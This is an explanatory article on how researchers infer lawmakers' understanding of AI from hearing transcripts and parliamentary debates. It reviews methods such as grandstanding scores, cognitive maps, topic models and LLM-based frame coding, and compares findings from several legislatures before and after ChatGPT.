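# What legislative hearings reveal about how lawmakers understand artificial intelligence

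## What hearings record and what can be inferred from them

In a legislative hearing, a committee of lawmakers questions witnesses, usually in public. The witnesses may be scholars, officials, campaigners or company executives. The committee may want their views on a bill, an account of how an existing law is working, or an introduction to a new subject. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things like recognise faces, translate or write text. It became a regular subject of hearings around 2016, when committees in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to call in specialists. It became prominent after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in fluent prose.

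Researchers use the large public record of these hearings to study how lawmakers understand AI, including which ideas members get from films and novels, which they get from expert witnesses or the companies that sell AI, and whether any of these ideas reach the law. The record is good evidence of what members said but weaker evidence of what they think. How much weaker depends on who chose the witnesses, who wrote the questions and whom the member hoped to reach.

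### How a hearing works

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) counts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. The majority party controls the committees, so the chair and the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually names one or two. A chair can assemble a one-sided panel, so LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* separates hearings in which every witness takes the same position from those with a range of opinion or neutral analysis. Witnesses submit written statements and read out a summary. Members then take turns, alternating between the parties. In the House of Representatives, each member has five minutes for both questions and answers. Senate committees set their own limits, commonly five to seven minutes. Staff draft many of the questions beforehand, but members don't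 have to use them. The Government Publishing Office eventually publishes a transcript together with the written statements.

British select committees, cross-party groups of members who examine a government department or a subject, hold inquiries that can last months. The committee announces a topic, invites written evidence from anyone, and then picks witnesses for oral sessions, largely on the advice of its permanent staff. The staff also write a brief with suggested questions, and members usually divide the topics among themselves beforehand. Members have no five-minute limit and may question one witness for several exchanges until the chair moves the session along. Parliament publishes a transcript soon afterwards and lets witnesses propose corrections.

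Committees of the European Parliament leave less room for conversation. Each political group, an alliance of like-minded national parties, appoints a coordinator, and the coordinators agree on the list of experts. After the experts' opening remarks, members get a minute or two each, often to ask a question that their own or their group's staff prepared, and the chair may collect several questions before anyone answers. A member who finds an answer evasive may have no chance to follow up. The Parliament normally publishes a programme, a video and brief minutes, but only occasionally a full transcript, so anyone who needs one must often make it from the video, sometimes relying on the interpreters' audio.

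Even a full transcript is edited. US House rules require a substantially verbatim account and let speakers correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. The reporters who produce Hansard, the official record of debate in Britain and several countries that adopted its practice, remove repetitions and correct obvious mistakes. In *The Increased Effect of Elections and Changing Prime Ministers on Topics Discussed*, a study of more than a century of Australian debates, Alexander and Alexander (2021) judged Hansard close enough to verbatim for computer analysis. They relied on Mollin (2008), who found that the British Hansard's departures from speech would matter only to specialised linguists, and Edwards (2016), who found that Hansard staff, rather than politicians, made most of the changes in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. These findings are reassuring for counting topics,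 but less so for judging how well a member grasped a technical term, because the false starts and half-finished sentences that editors remove are part of the evidence. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park (2021) found that American transcripts had inconsistent speaker labels and documents inserted in the middle of statements, which had to be cleaned up by hand and by program. A careless search could credit a member with the words of an attached newspaper article.

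### Hearings, debates, reports and resolutions

In a hearing, a lawmaker has to deal on the spot with somebody who knows the subject. Commentators on AI policy sometimes cite research on other parliamentary texts as if it described hearings, but those texts are produced differently. In a plenary debate, members address the whole chamber, most of them from prepared remarks, and no witness is there to contradict them. Staff draft a committee report, and members amend it until a majority will sign it. A resolution is even further from any one person's thinking, since political groups bargain over its wording before the chamber votes. A striking phrase in a resolution may have come from a single drafter, and the members who voted for the text may never have noticed it.

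Existing research focuses heavily on debates, partly because parliaments publish them in large, regular files. In *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates*, Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020) reviewed the automatic analysis of opinion in such transcripts and found 61 studies, including 31 on the US Congress, nine on the British Parliament and five on the European Parliament. Computer scientists have studied hearings less, as Irani, Park and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*. They compared American hearings on abortion and genetically modified organisms with discussions on Reddit, an online forum, and found the hearings more structured but less participatory, as one would expect when a chair decides who speaks.

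### One question, three findings

Researchers who read these texts look for different things in them. Suppose that a senator puts this (invented) question to a professor of computer science:

"You've told us these systems teach themselves things nobody programmed. If we make American companies get a licence first, doesn't China get there before us, and what happens then to the factory workers in my state?"

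A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a speaker emphasizes. A researcher sorting speeches by frame would file this one under competition with China, or under jobs, and would probably ignore the opening sentence. A *narrative* is a story with a setting, characters (heroes, villains, victims or beneficiaries) and a moral that points to a policy. Here the setting is a race, the American companies are the heroes, China is the villain, the factory workers are the likely victims, and the moral is to leave the companies alone. Studies that count frames and narratives in parliaments use material like this.

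A *mental model* is a person's working picture of what a thing is, how it behaves and what can be done about it. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011) describes such models as "personal, internal representations of external reality" that people use to reason and make decisions. The term is loose, and *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes earlier writers who complained that it was everywhere and hardly anyone defined it. The senator's opening sentence is the most interesting part for a researcher studying the senator's mental model, because it suggests a picture of AI as something that acquires abilities its makers did not intend. The rest adds the beliefs that AI development has a finishing line and that a licence would slow the companies down. The senator may not have noticed the tension between the two parts, since it isn't clear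 that finishing first is an advantage if nobody chooses what these systems learn.

Frames and narratives are features of a speech, so a researcher can report them correctly even if the speaker was insincere. A mental model is part of how a person thinks, so the claim that a senator has a particular picture of AI goes beyond what the transcript contains.

### From the words to the person

Four things have to hold before that claim is safe.

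1. The senator said these words, in this order, and they did not come from an editor or an attachment.
2. The senator understood and accepted them. If an aide wrote the question that morning, it may show the aide's picture of AI, or that of whoever briefed the aide.
3. The senator was not carrying out a party's plan. Party leaders encourage members to repeat the same themes, a practice that political scientists call message politics, and a line about China may be that week's theme.
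4. The senator was asking the witness, and not performing for voters, donors or the evening news.

A member who favours licences might also ask this question to give a friendly professor a chance to rebut the objection. Someone who read only the question would wrongly conclude that the member opposed licences.

Political scientists have studied the third and fourth conditions as *grandstanding*. Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. She placed factual descriptions and questions that sought facts or expert opinion at the other end of the scale. She then paid 169 online workers, who had passed a test, to compare pairs drawn from 3,000 paragraphs of members' statements and choose the more grandstanding one. They made 30,000 comparisons. In one practice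 pair, the paragraph that counted as more grandstanding came from a member who declared a passion for a programme and demanded to know why the administration wanted to cut it by nearly 40 percent. In the other, a member asked how to keep military medical staff ready.

A statistical model turned these choices into scores. As Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, set it out, a worker picks paragraph X over paragraph Y with probability

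exp(b(x − y)) / (1 + exp(b(x − y))),

where x and y are the two paragraphs' scores and b is the worker's reliability. Equal scores give even odds, and the larger the gap, the surer a reliable worker's choice. Park trained software on the scored paragraphs and applied it to 1,026,677 statements from 12,820 House hearings held between 1997 and 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs that she had kept back, the software's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.70. That amounts to about half of the variation, which is respectable for averages over many statements and poor for judging any single remark.

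Park's main result is that members grandstand more when they have less power to legislate. The same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority party than in the majority when the two parties split control of the presidency and Congress, and about 1.3 points higher when one party held both. Members who sat on one of four powerful committees, where the chair introduces most of the important bills, scored 2.5 points higher there than in their other committees. For committees on foreign affairs and security, where the president dominates, the difference was 2.1 points. None of these shifts is large compared with the 4.3 points by which one member's score typically varies from term to term. But because Park compared members with themselves, the shifts reflect members' circumstances rather than their personalities.

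The score does not measure sincerity, though. A member who sincerely fears facial recognition and denounces a police chief for using it will score high, while a bored member who reads a factual question from a staff brief will score low. The denunciation may be better evidence of a member's mental model of the technology.

*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) sorted a sample of hearings from the same two decades by purpose. Hearings about a problem without a specific remedy scored about 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than hearings on a specific proposal, and about 1.4 points higher than hearings on how an existing policy was working. Hearings on science and technology had the lowest average of any subject. An early AI hearing with no bill under consideration therefore combines the purpose associated with the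 most grandstanding and the subject associated with the least, so the two findings suggest opposite expectations. Lewallen, Park and Theriault also suspected that the politics of technology was changing. They were writing after a January 2024 Senate session on children's safety online, at which Senator Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that he had blood on his hands.

Members may have an electoral reason to perform. Park found that a ten-point rise in a member's score went with a gain of about 0.7 percentage points in vote share at the next election. She called the link correlational, since something else that changed between terms could explain both. The link was positive only in hearings where many members spoke, and it was negative in thinly attended ones. If attendance is a fair sign of publicity, as she assumed, researchers should trust members' words least in a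 session with a famous chief executive, and a poorly attended session on technical standards may be more informative than it seems.

### Drawing maps of what policymakers believe

In *Structure of decision*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1976) offered a more systematic way to infer beliefs from words. His *cognitive map* is a diagram of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a particular problem. I. N. Gallhofer described the procedure in a review that the Dutch statistical society VVSOR (2020) has put online. A coder breaks a text into simple assertions, each with a cause, a link and an effect. The link is positive if the cause promotes the effect, negative if it hinders it, and neutral if it makes no difference. The coder then merges the assertions into one diagram of points and arrows that runs from the policy options to the things the speaker values.

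The senator's question yields a chain of three negative links: a licence slows American companies, faster American companies make a Chinese lead less likely, and a Chinese lead reduces factory jobs. *Comparative Cognitive Mapping Guidelines* (Van Esch and Joosen, 2015), a manual for research on how leaders handle crises, treats a chain as positive if it has an even number of negative links and negative if it has an odd number. By the senator's own stated beliefs, then, a licence is bad for jobs, and a consistent senator who cares about those jobs should vote against it. Gallhofer objected that the rule cannot choose between two options that both come out positive. The chain also leaves out the remark that the systems teach themselves, because the senator didn't connect it to anything. A map records the causal part of a mental model but loses much of the person's picture of what the thing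 is.

Axelrod's best-known case was the Eastern Committee, the body within the British War Cabinet that debated policy towards Persia and the Middle East in 1918. It suited him because its members talked at length and the minutes recorded their discussions. A complete printed set survives in the Qatar Digital Library's *Papers of the War Cabinet's Eastern Committee*. He later coded the detailed records of three confidential foreign policy settings and found, in *Argumentation in Foreign Policy Settings* (Axelrod 1977), that participants backed few of their assertions with specific evidence. Their criticism did not single out minor points, and arguments they had not yet taken into account seemed to persuade them. This last finding bears on AI hearings, where so much is new to the members. A witness may persuade them more by raising a point they had never considered than by proving one.

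Confidentiality matters here, however. Those in the room had strategies of their own, but they were speaking only to the people in front of them, while a public hearing has several audiences at once. Van Esch and Joosen wrote that speeches may carry a speechwriter's ideas, and that interviews are more spontaneous but open to the interviewer's influence. They therefore stopped claiming access to leaders' inner thoughts and studied their ideas as part of their public role. That is enough for some purposes. If a senator's office keeps producing the China argument and the senator votes accordingly, it matters little to the companies whether the senator believes it. But belief matters a good deal to the claim that lawmakers *misunderstand* AI, because someone has to hold the mistaken belief.

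### What would make the inference stronger

Unscripted follow-up questions are the most revealing part of a transcript. In the Eastern Committee's minutes at the Qatar Digital Library, the diplomat Sir Charles Marling tells the committee that most Persians would be delighted to see the British, but not the tribesmen. Lord Robert Cecil immediately asks, "Because we should interfere with their trade?" No aide could have written that question in advance, because Cecil was guessing at the reason for an answer he had just heard. His guess shows which explanation came to him first. The equivalent in an AI hearing is a question that builds on the witness's last answer, correctly or not. British select committees give members more room for such questions than the five-minute turns in Washington do, and much more than European Parliament sessions that take questions in batches. Within Congress, committee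 chairs are worth watching because they control the clock, and Park found that their statements scored more than four points lower for grandstanding than those of ordinary members.

Following one member across several years also helps. If a representative describes AI the same way in opposition and in the majority, and before a packed room and an empty one, party strategy becomes a less likely explanation, though members can repeat a favourite talking point for as long as they hold a belief. Changes are also hard to interpret. Park found that in about 28 percent of comparisons between one term and the next, a member's grandstanding score moved by more than the usual 4.3 points, with no consistent pattern over time. A senator who sounds alarmed in 2023 and relaxed in 2025 may therefore have learned something about AI, or may only have changed style.

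Evidence from outside the hearing is the hardest to find. It has to be independent, so a press release written by the same staff on the same afternoon does not qualify. Bills, amendments and votes are better evidence because they carry some political risk for the member, but they also reflect party bargaining. Members have no votes to gain from their answers in a survey or an experiment, such as one that researchers ran with American state legislators. A member who tells a hearing that machines will soon escape their makers' control, and says the same on a confidential questionnaire, probably believes it.

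## Counting topics, frames and stories across parliaments

Researchers who study thousands of speeches at once can partly avoid the problem of inferring one member's beliefs from a few sentences, because even a line written by an aide is part of what the legislature says about AI in public. They examine how often members raise AI, which aspect of it they emphasize and what story they tell about it. Nearly all of these researchers use plenary debates. Close readings of hearings, such as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of six US Senate hearings, cover far less text.

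### How often AI comes up

The most widely quoted counts come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) charted mentions of artificial intelligence and machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in three legislatures from 2011 to 2020. In 2020, mentions were still rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament but fell in the Canadian Parliament. The US figures came from the Congressional Record, which covers floor speeches in both chambers. Committee hearings are published separately, so the US count left out the sessions at which members questioned experts about AI.

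Later editions cover many more countries, but their figures are inconsistent. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes the 2024 edition, which counted 1,247 mentions in legislative proceedings in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, across 49 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, across 75 countries, and puts the growth since 2016 at more than ninefold. Because the two editions differ by more than 600 mentions for 2023, only changes within a single edition are meaningful. Combining the 2024 edition's figure for 2023 with the 2025 edition's figure for 2024 would show a fall of 13 percent, whereas the 2025 edition alone shows a rise of 21 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on US congressional hearings, separate from other legislative records.

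A raw count also rises when a parliament simply talks more. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg avoided this by using shares. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from plenary debates held in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms in each parliament's languages. The share of speeches containing such words rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The share of these speeches that linked the technology to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent.

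Multiplying the two pairs of figures shows that speech about AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent of everything members said. AI's share of all speech grew by a factor of 1.6, and work's share of speech about AI grew by a factor of 1.9. The distinction matters for every study in this section. Even after three years of headlines about chatbots, more than 98 percent of speeches contained none of the search words.

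### From a pile of speeches to a list of frames

The results of a frame study depend on how its texts are chosen. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes how a team chose texts from the British Parliament. The team found 1,025 speeches between 2015 and July 2022 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". More than 250 of them came from 2018, when Parliament debated a House of Lords committee's report on AI. Many speakers that year mentioned AI only in a list of modern technologies. A program given these speeches in full would have grouped them largely by their other subjects, so the team kept only the sentences that mentioned AI. Those sentences were harder to interpret on their own, and the researchers had to keep going back to the full speeches.

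They also had to remove *stopwords*, the words a program should ignore. Every such study removes "the" and "of", but this team also removed parliamentary courtesies such as "noble Lady", which had made up most of a word cloud of the most frequent words in the British debates.

The next step is to group the texts, and this is the job of a topic model. The classic version, *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. The chance that a given word in text d is the word w is then

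p(w | d) = Σ p(w | k) × p(k | d),

where the sum runs over all topics k. Suppose that one topic uses the word "bias" for 2 percent of its words and another never uses it. A speech that draws three quarters of its words from the first topic and one quarter from the second should use "bias" for about 1.5 percent of its words. The program sees only the words. It starts from a guess about both sets of probabilities and adjusts them until they account for the texts as well as possible. Nobody tells it what a topic is, but the researcher has to decide in advance how many there will be. Maël Kubli, a political scientist in Zurich, lists this sensitivity among the method's main weaknesses in a 2025 study of European debates that comes up again below. *Structural topic models* add information about each text, such as its date or the speaker's party, and estimate how the mixture varies with it.

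Researchers applied such models to parliaments well before AI was a political subject. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) used a related technique on 210,247 speeches by 1,735 members between 1999 and 2014. The technique splits a large table of texts and words into two smaller ones, one linking texts to topics and the other linking topics to words.

Newer studies of AI debates often use *BERTopic*. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together even if they share few words. A second program looks for dense clusters among these points. BERTopic then describes each cluster by its most distinctive words, and scores a word by multiplying its frequency in the cluster by

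log(1 + A / f),

where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is the word's frequency in all clusters together. In a collection of AI speeches the word "intelligence" turns up everywhere, so f is large and the score low. A word like "radiology" scores high in the one cluster that uses it. Real speeches seldom fall into neat clusters, though. The Helsinki team used a similar procedure and, finding no clear boundaries, set the number of clusters to four by hand. They came out as health care, data protection, Brexit and industry.

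The program produces lists of words, which people have to turn into frames. A list with "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" at the top might belong under ethics, or under regulation if the speakers were discussing a bill against biased software. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, show how much work this takes. BERTopic found 227 clusters in eight European policy documents. Two specialists separately gave each cluster one to three themes, then met to settle their differences, and finished with 100 themes. They could not interpret about 14 percent of the clusters.

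Researchers can skip the discovery stage by sorting texts into existing categories. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) applied the policy areas of the Comparative Agendas Project, a list that political scientists use to compare countries, to more than eight million speeches in European parliaments. A large language model labelled a set of examples, and smaller models trained on them labelled the rest. Fixed categories make it easy to compare parliaments or decades, but they cannot reveal a way of talking about AI that the list's designers did not anticipate.

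Once the frames have names, the researcher compares periods, and differences in how the speeches were selected can distort the comparison. The Helsinki team's first collection stopped in July 2022, so the team gathered a second set of 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024. It had chosen the early speeches because they mentioned AI anywhere, and it chose the later ones because the debate had AI in its title. In the second set, the Brexit cluster faded and a new one about the risks of AI appeared. Pretnar Žagar took this as an encouraging change in the debate and connected it with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. She may well be right, but some of the new cluster may come from the change in the search, because a member speaking in a debate on AI is more likely to discuss its risks than one who lists AI among the industries of the future.

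### How a frame can grow tenfold and stay the same

Even with a consistent search, a frame can grow in two ways. This table uses invented numbers for a parliament with 20,000 speeches in each of two periods, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

| (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches that mention AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| – mainly about ethics | 30 | 300 |
| – mainly about regulation | 30 | 300 |
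| – mainly about defence | 20 | 200 |
| – mainly about the economy | 20 | 200 |
| Ethics as a share of AI speeches | 30% | 30% |
| Ethics as a share of all speeches | 0.15% | 1.5% |

Mentions of ethics have risen tenfold, but the members who talk about AI are no more interested in its ethics than before. The rise shows that ethics takes up more of the chamber's time, not that members consider it a more important part of AI. Ethics and regulation together account for 540 of the 900 additional speeches, so a researcher could truthfully write that these two concerns drove most of the growth, but that would wrongly suggest that the parliament's view of AI had changed.

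Shares from the early years are also less reliable because there were fewer speeches. If the 100 early speeches are treated as a sample of what members might have said, the 30 percent share has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about three points for 1,000 speeches. An apparent rise from 30 to 36 percent could be chance variation in the small early sample. The Helsinki team's British collection has only four documents from 2015.

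### Four legislatures before and after ChatGPT

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT. It uses transcripts of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, a BERTopic model grouped the material, and two coders independently sorted the groups into interpretable themes.

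Talk about AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after the release of ChatGPT, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise. But American lawmakers stressed defence, Singapore's connected AI with economic innovation and worker training, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss lawmakers said comparatively little, mostly about regulation. Suter and colleagues attribute these differences to national and geopolitical priorities.

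A simultaneous rise in four parliaments is good evidence that ChatGPT, or the publicity around it, was the cause. A single report or bill can produce a spike in one parliament, as the House of Lords report did in 2018, but each parliament has its own calendar. The European Parliament was working on a law about AI at the time and would have talked about it more anyway. But the Swiss and Singaporean parliaments were not voting on that law, and their members also began to talk more about AI.

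The national emphases are harder to interpret. The US Congress passes a military policy bill every year, so its members regularly have occasion to mention AI and weapons in the same speech. The European Parliament has little say over armies but a lot over the rules for products sold in Europe. If members mostly discuss AI when a bill requires it, the frames reflect the legislature's work at least as much as how its members understand AI. An American senator and a European member could understand AI in the same way and still produce the contrast that Suter and colleagues found.

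Chueri and Törnberg's later figures support the finding for Singapore, which together with Taiwan devoted the largest share of its speeches to AI and work. In the same data, lawmakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity when they spoke about AI and jobs, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy focused more on the threat.

### Heroes, beneficiaries and morals in the European Parliament

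In *Narrating the AI Act* (*Government Information Quarterly*, 2026), Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer reported that the European Parliament's narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and that the launch of ChatGPT had little effect on them. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), the German research institute where Goldmann works, summarises the results in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

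Goldmann and Plümer were studying narratives, which need a different kind of coding from topics. Goldmann's related work uses the *Narrative Policy Framework*, a method for breaking political stories into parts so that researchers can count them. The coder reads a passage and records its setting, characters and moral, and also its plot. A hero acts to solve the problem, a villain causes it, a victim suffers from it, and a beneficiary gains from the proposed solution. Suppose a parliamentary text contained this invented passage:

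"Patients will gain from earlier diagnoses if Parliament sets clear rules that the large platforms cannot evade."

The passage is set in health care, with Parliament as the hero, patients as the beneficiaries and the platforms as the villains, and its moral is to adopt clear rules. A topic model would probably group it with other passages about hospitals, and a frame study might classify it under regulation, but neither would record that Parliament is the hero.

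The plot is the most informative part of a narrative. In a *story of control*, a problem that might seem beyond anyone's power turns out to be manageable with the right policy. A *story of decline* describes things getting worse, and a *story of rising* describes them getting better. *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, a conference paper by Goldmann, compares 18 documents from the European Parliament, dated 2020 to 2024, with 25 from the German Bundestag, dated 2018 to 2024. Hand coding produced about 1,400 narratives, or roughly 33 per document. In this preliminary analysis, both parliaments mostly told stories of control. The second most common plot was rising in the European Parliament and decline in the Bundestag. Both parliaments referred to an international "AI race".

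The 2026 article's findings are of the same kind. According to the CAIS summary, the Parliament's narratives relied on heroes and beneficiaries, the belief that governments can manage AI, and calls for coordinated regulation. Their settings ranged from police and surveillance technology to global competition.

If the article draws on the same 18 documents, or a similar number, its evidence is detailed but sparse for each year. Eighteen documents over five years is fewer than four a year, so a single long report could dominate the picture for any year. The coding also depends on judgment, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a text that welcomes AI but asks for safeguards counts as a story of rising or of control.

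### Whether the two results conflict

Suter and colleagues found a steep change after ChatGPT's release, while Goldmann and Plümer found almost none. The results appear to contradict each other, and readers who rely on only one study will reach opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT changed lawmakers' minds, depending on which they choose.

Most of the disagreement arises because the two teams counted different things. Suter and colleagues measured how much members talked about AI and which aspects they raised. Goldmann and Plümer measured the plots and characters in the stories members told. In the invented parliament above, all 100 early speeches and all 1,000 later ones could tell the story of a wise legislature that controls a powerful technology. The volume would rise tenfold while the narrative stayed the same. The two results are also consistent on Europe. Suter and colleagues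 found an emphasis on ethical governance there, which is what one would expect from members who most often tell a story of control.

Topics can also change while the narrative stays the same. Golpayegani and colleagues found that EU policy documents shifted from ethical principles, data governance and vulnerable groups before the 2024 AI Act to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment afterwards. Attention to the environment and the future of work faded. Much of this change reflects the type of document, since the early ones were expert guidelines and recommendations, while the later ones include binding law and guidance on applying it. But a researcher coding narratives would probably have classified the whole series as stories of control.

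The studies also used different material. Suter and colleagues worked with speeches, in which a member can react to a new product within days. Goldmann and Plümer worked with parliamentary documents, though Goldmann's conference paper describes its focus as debates and publications, so the collection may mix spoken and written texts. Where it includes reports and resolutions, a finding of stability is more likely, because these negotiated texts often repeat wording agreed in earlier ones.

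The studies also start in different years. Suter and colleagues' begins in 2014, when few politicians anywhere talked about AI. Goldmann and Plümer's begins in 2020, when the European Parliament was already adopting resolutions about the ethics of AI, so it doesn't cover any change in the Parliament's narratives between 2014 and 2020.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. By the time it did, the Parliament was already working on a law based on the premise that the right rules can make AI safe. Members who decided in 2023 that nobody could control these systems would have found it hard to say so in a text supporting the Act. The stability that Goldmann and Plümer found may therefore reflect the Parliament's commitment to the bill more than its members' beliefs, and some members may have been much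 more worried in private.

The results would truly conflict if one study found new heroes, villains or morals in the same speeches where the other found none. Nobody has published that comparison. It would need plenary speeches from 2014 onwards, coded for both topic and plot, and it would have to continue past 2024 because the debate has changed since then. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press, reports that several members compared the potential risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons at a plenary debate in October 2026. The Irish member Michael McNamara said that Europe would have to talk to China. This makes China a partner in preventing a disaster, rather than the rival it is in the "AI race" story. The moral is still international coordination, though, and the members who made the comparison apparently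 still thought that governments could manage the danger. A coder might well record this as the existing story of control, with a new setting and a new role for China.

### Nineteen thousand sentences

*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) comes closest to providing a suitable collection. It contains 5,019 speeches from 133 European Parliament debates between 2000 and 2023 that mentioned AI in their title or content. Kubli divided the speeches into 19,538 sentences. One speech can praise AI in medicine and condemn it in policing, and a single label for the whole speech would miss one of these views. However, splitting speeches removes context, and a sentence such as "This must never happen again" means little by itself. Kubli also used machine translation for speeches in 15 of the languages and excluded four others, including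 Latvian and Maltese.

Meta's language model LLaMA 3 identified whether each sentence framed AI in a particular way and, if so, summarised the frame in ten words or fewer. It then proposed 83 categories, many of them overlapping, from batches of these summaries. Kubli cut them down by hand to benefits, risks, ethics, regulation, impact, innovation, development, potential, limitations and concerns, plus a category for sentences with no frame. The model then rated from 1 to 7 how well each category suited each sentence and chose the best one or two.

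Two research assistants separately coded 1,250 of the sentences as a check. They agreed 89 percent of the time on whether a sentence contained a frame, which corresponds to 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree. Alpha fell to 0.60 when they had to identify the frame, below the minimum of about 0.67 that content analysts usually accept. The coders probably disagreed because the categories overlap. Someone who fears that AI will eliminate jobs could be expressing a risk, a concern or an impact, and "benefits" and "potential" are nearly as hard to separate.

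Kubli then tested the model on the 996 sentences left after the coders' disagreements had been filtered out, which makes the test easier than the full task. The model chose the same frame as the humans 79 percent of the time. Its *recall*, the proportion of sentences with a given frame that it found, was 0.74, but its *precision*, the proportion of its labels that were correct, was only 0.40. At these rates, if 100 sentences contained a frame, the model would find 74 of them and wrongly label another 111, for a total of 185, nearly twice the true number. The trend could still be right if the model made the same errors every year, but it may not have, because the vocabulary of the debates changed so much after 2022.

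Kubli's study tested the method and gives no shares of frames by year, so it cannot settle the question about ChatGPT. It does show how much error a chart of frames may contain. Newer models and simpler categories reduce the problem. Chueri and Törnberg used a 2026 Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it only whether a speech presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity, and which of four kinds of response it favoured. On 538 speeches that a person had coded, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.89 for diagnosis and 0.88 for response. They also gave a second coder 190 speeches chosen to be difficult. On a measure similar to alpha, agreement on whether a speech was about AI and work fell from an almost perfect 0.95 to 0.68.

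### Parties, experts and officials in Germany

Counts for a whole parliament do not show who is speaking. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) distinguished between speakers in Germany, where the government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018. They collected 6,421 statements by parties, interest groups, companies, scientists and officials, with 2,081 from Bundestag debates between November 2017 and November 2019, 3,762 from a public consultation on the strategy and 578 from two newspapers. A person read each text and noted who was speaking, for which organisation and which policy area they connected with AI, using the categories of the Comparative Agendas Project. Software then drew a network linking speakers to policy areas, with thicker lines where a speaker raised an area more often. Lemke and colleagues counted each area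 only once per text so that people who spoke at length would not look more committed than those who spoke briefly.

Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and civil rights received less attention. But nearly three fifths of the statements came from the consultation, in which companies and business groups were more active than citizens' groups. In a separate word count, technology was most prominent in the newspapers and the consultation. Members of the Bundestag talked more about government operations and international cooperation, along with civil rights, labour and education. Applying the overall result to lawmakers would therefore attribute industry's priorities to them.

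Members of every party linked AI to technology and commerce. Beyond that, most seem to have used AI as a new reason to discuss subjects their party was already known for. The Greens brought up the environment and transport, while the Social Democrats talked about jobs and education. The far-right AfD talked about crime, civil rights and foreign trade, and the Left party about civil rights and social welfare. Officials did much the same in the newspapers, where the health ministry spoke about AI only in connection with health and the transport ministry only in connection with transport.

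In the German consultation, scientists' picture of AI differed only slightly from that of companies, although scientific advice is one place where lawmakers might get a different view. Scientists, companies and business groups all tied AI most strongly to technology, government operations and commerce. Citizens' groups talked about other policy areas, so the two camps rarely argued with each other directly.

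Lemke and colleagues also found that the attention each policy area received in the strategy correlated at 0.90 with the attention it received in the consultation, 0.77 with that in the newspapers and 0.51 with that in the Bundestag. The close match with the consultation was likely because respondents were commenting on parts of the strategy itself, so these figures are weak evidence that the government listened to industry and ignored parliament. The opposition accounts for much of the weaker match with the Bundestag, since the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats stressed education and commerce, as the strategy did.

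All of this happened before ChatGPT, when AI was a specialist subject in Germany. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, party still mattered after 2023, but mainly in what members said about AI and work and hardly at all in how often they raised it. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat. Between 80 and 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat as well. Social Democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often.

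Radical-right members kept to their parties' existing vocabulary and, like the mainstream right, talked about competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This was surprising because earlier research had linked exposure to automation with support for these parties, which gave them an electoral reason to warn about lost jobs.

Of the responses members proposed, 55.2 percent were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8 percent for regulation or restriction and 20.6 percent for training. Only 2.3 percent were for compensating workers who lose out, although economists and political scientists had expected compensation to be the main issue. Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for country, year and type of party. They do not claim that entering government changes what members say. If it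 does, an election could change how a parliament frames AI within a year, even if its members have learned nothing new about it.

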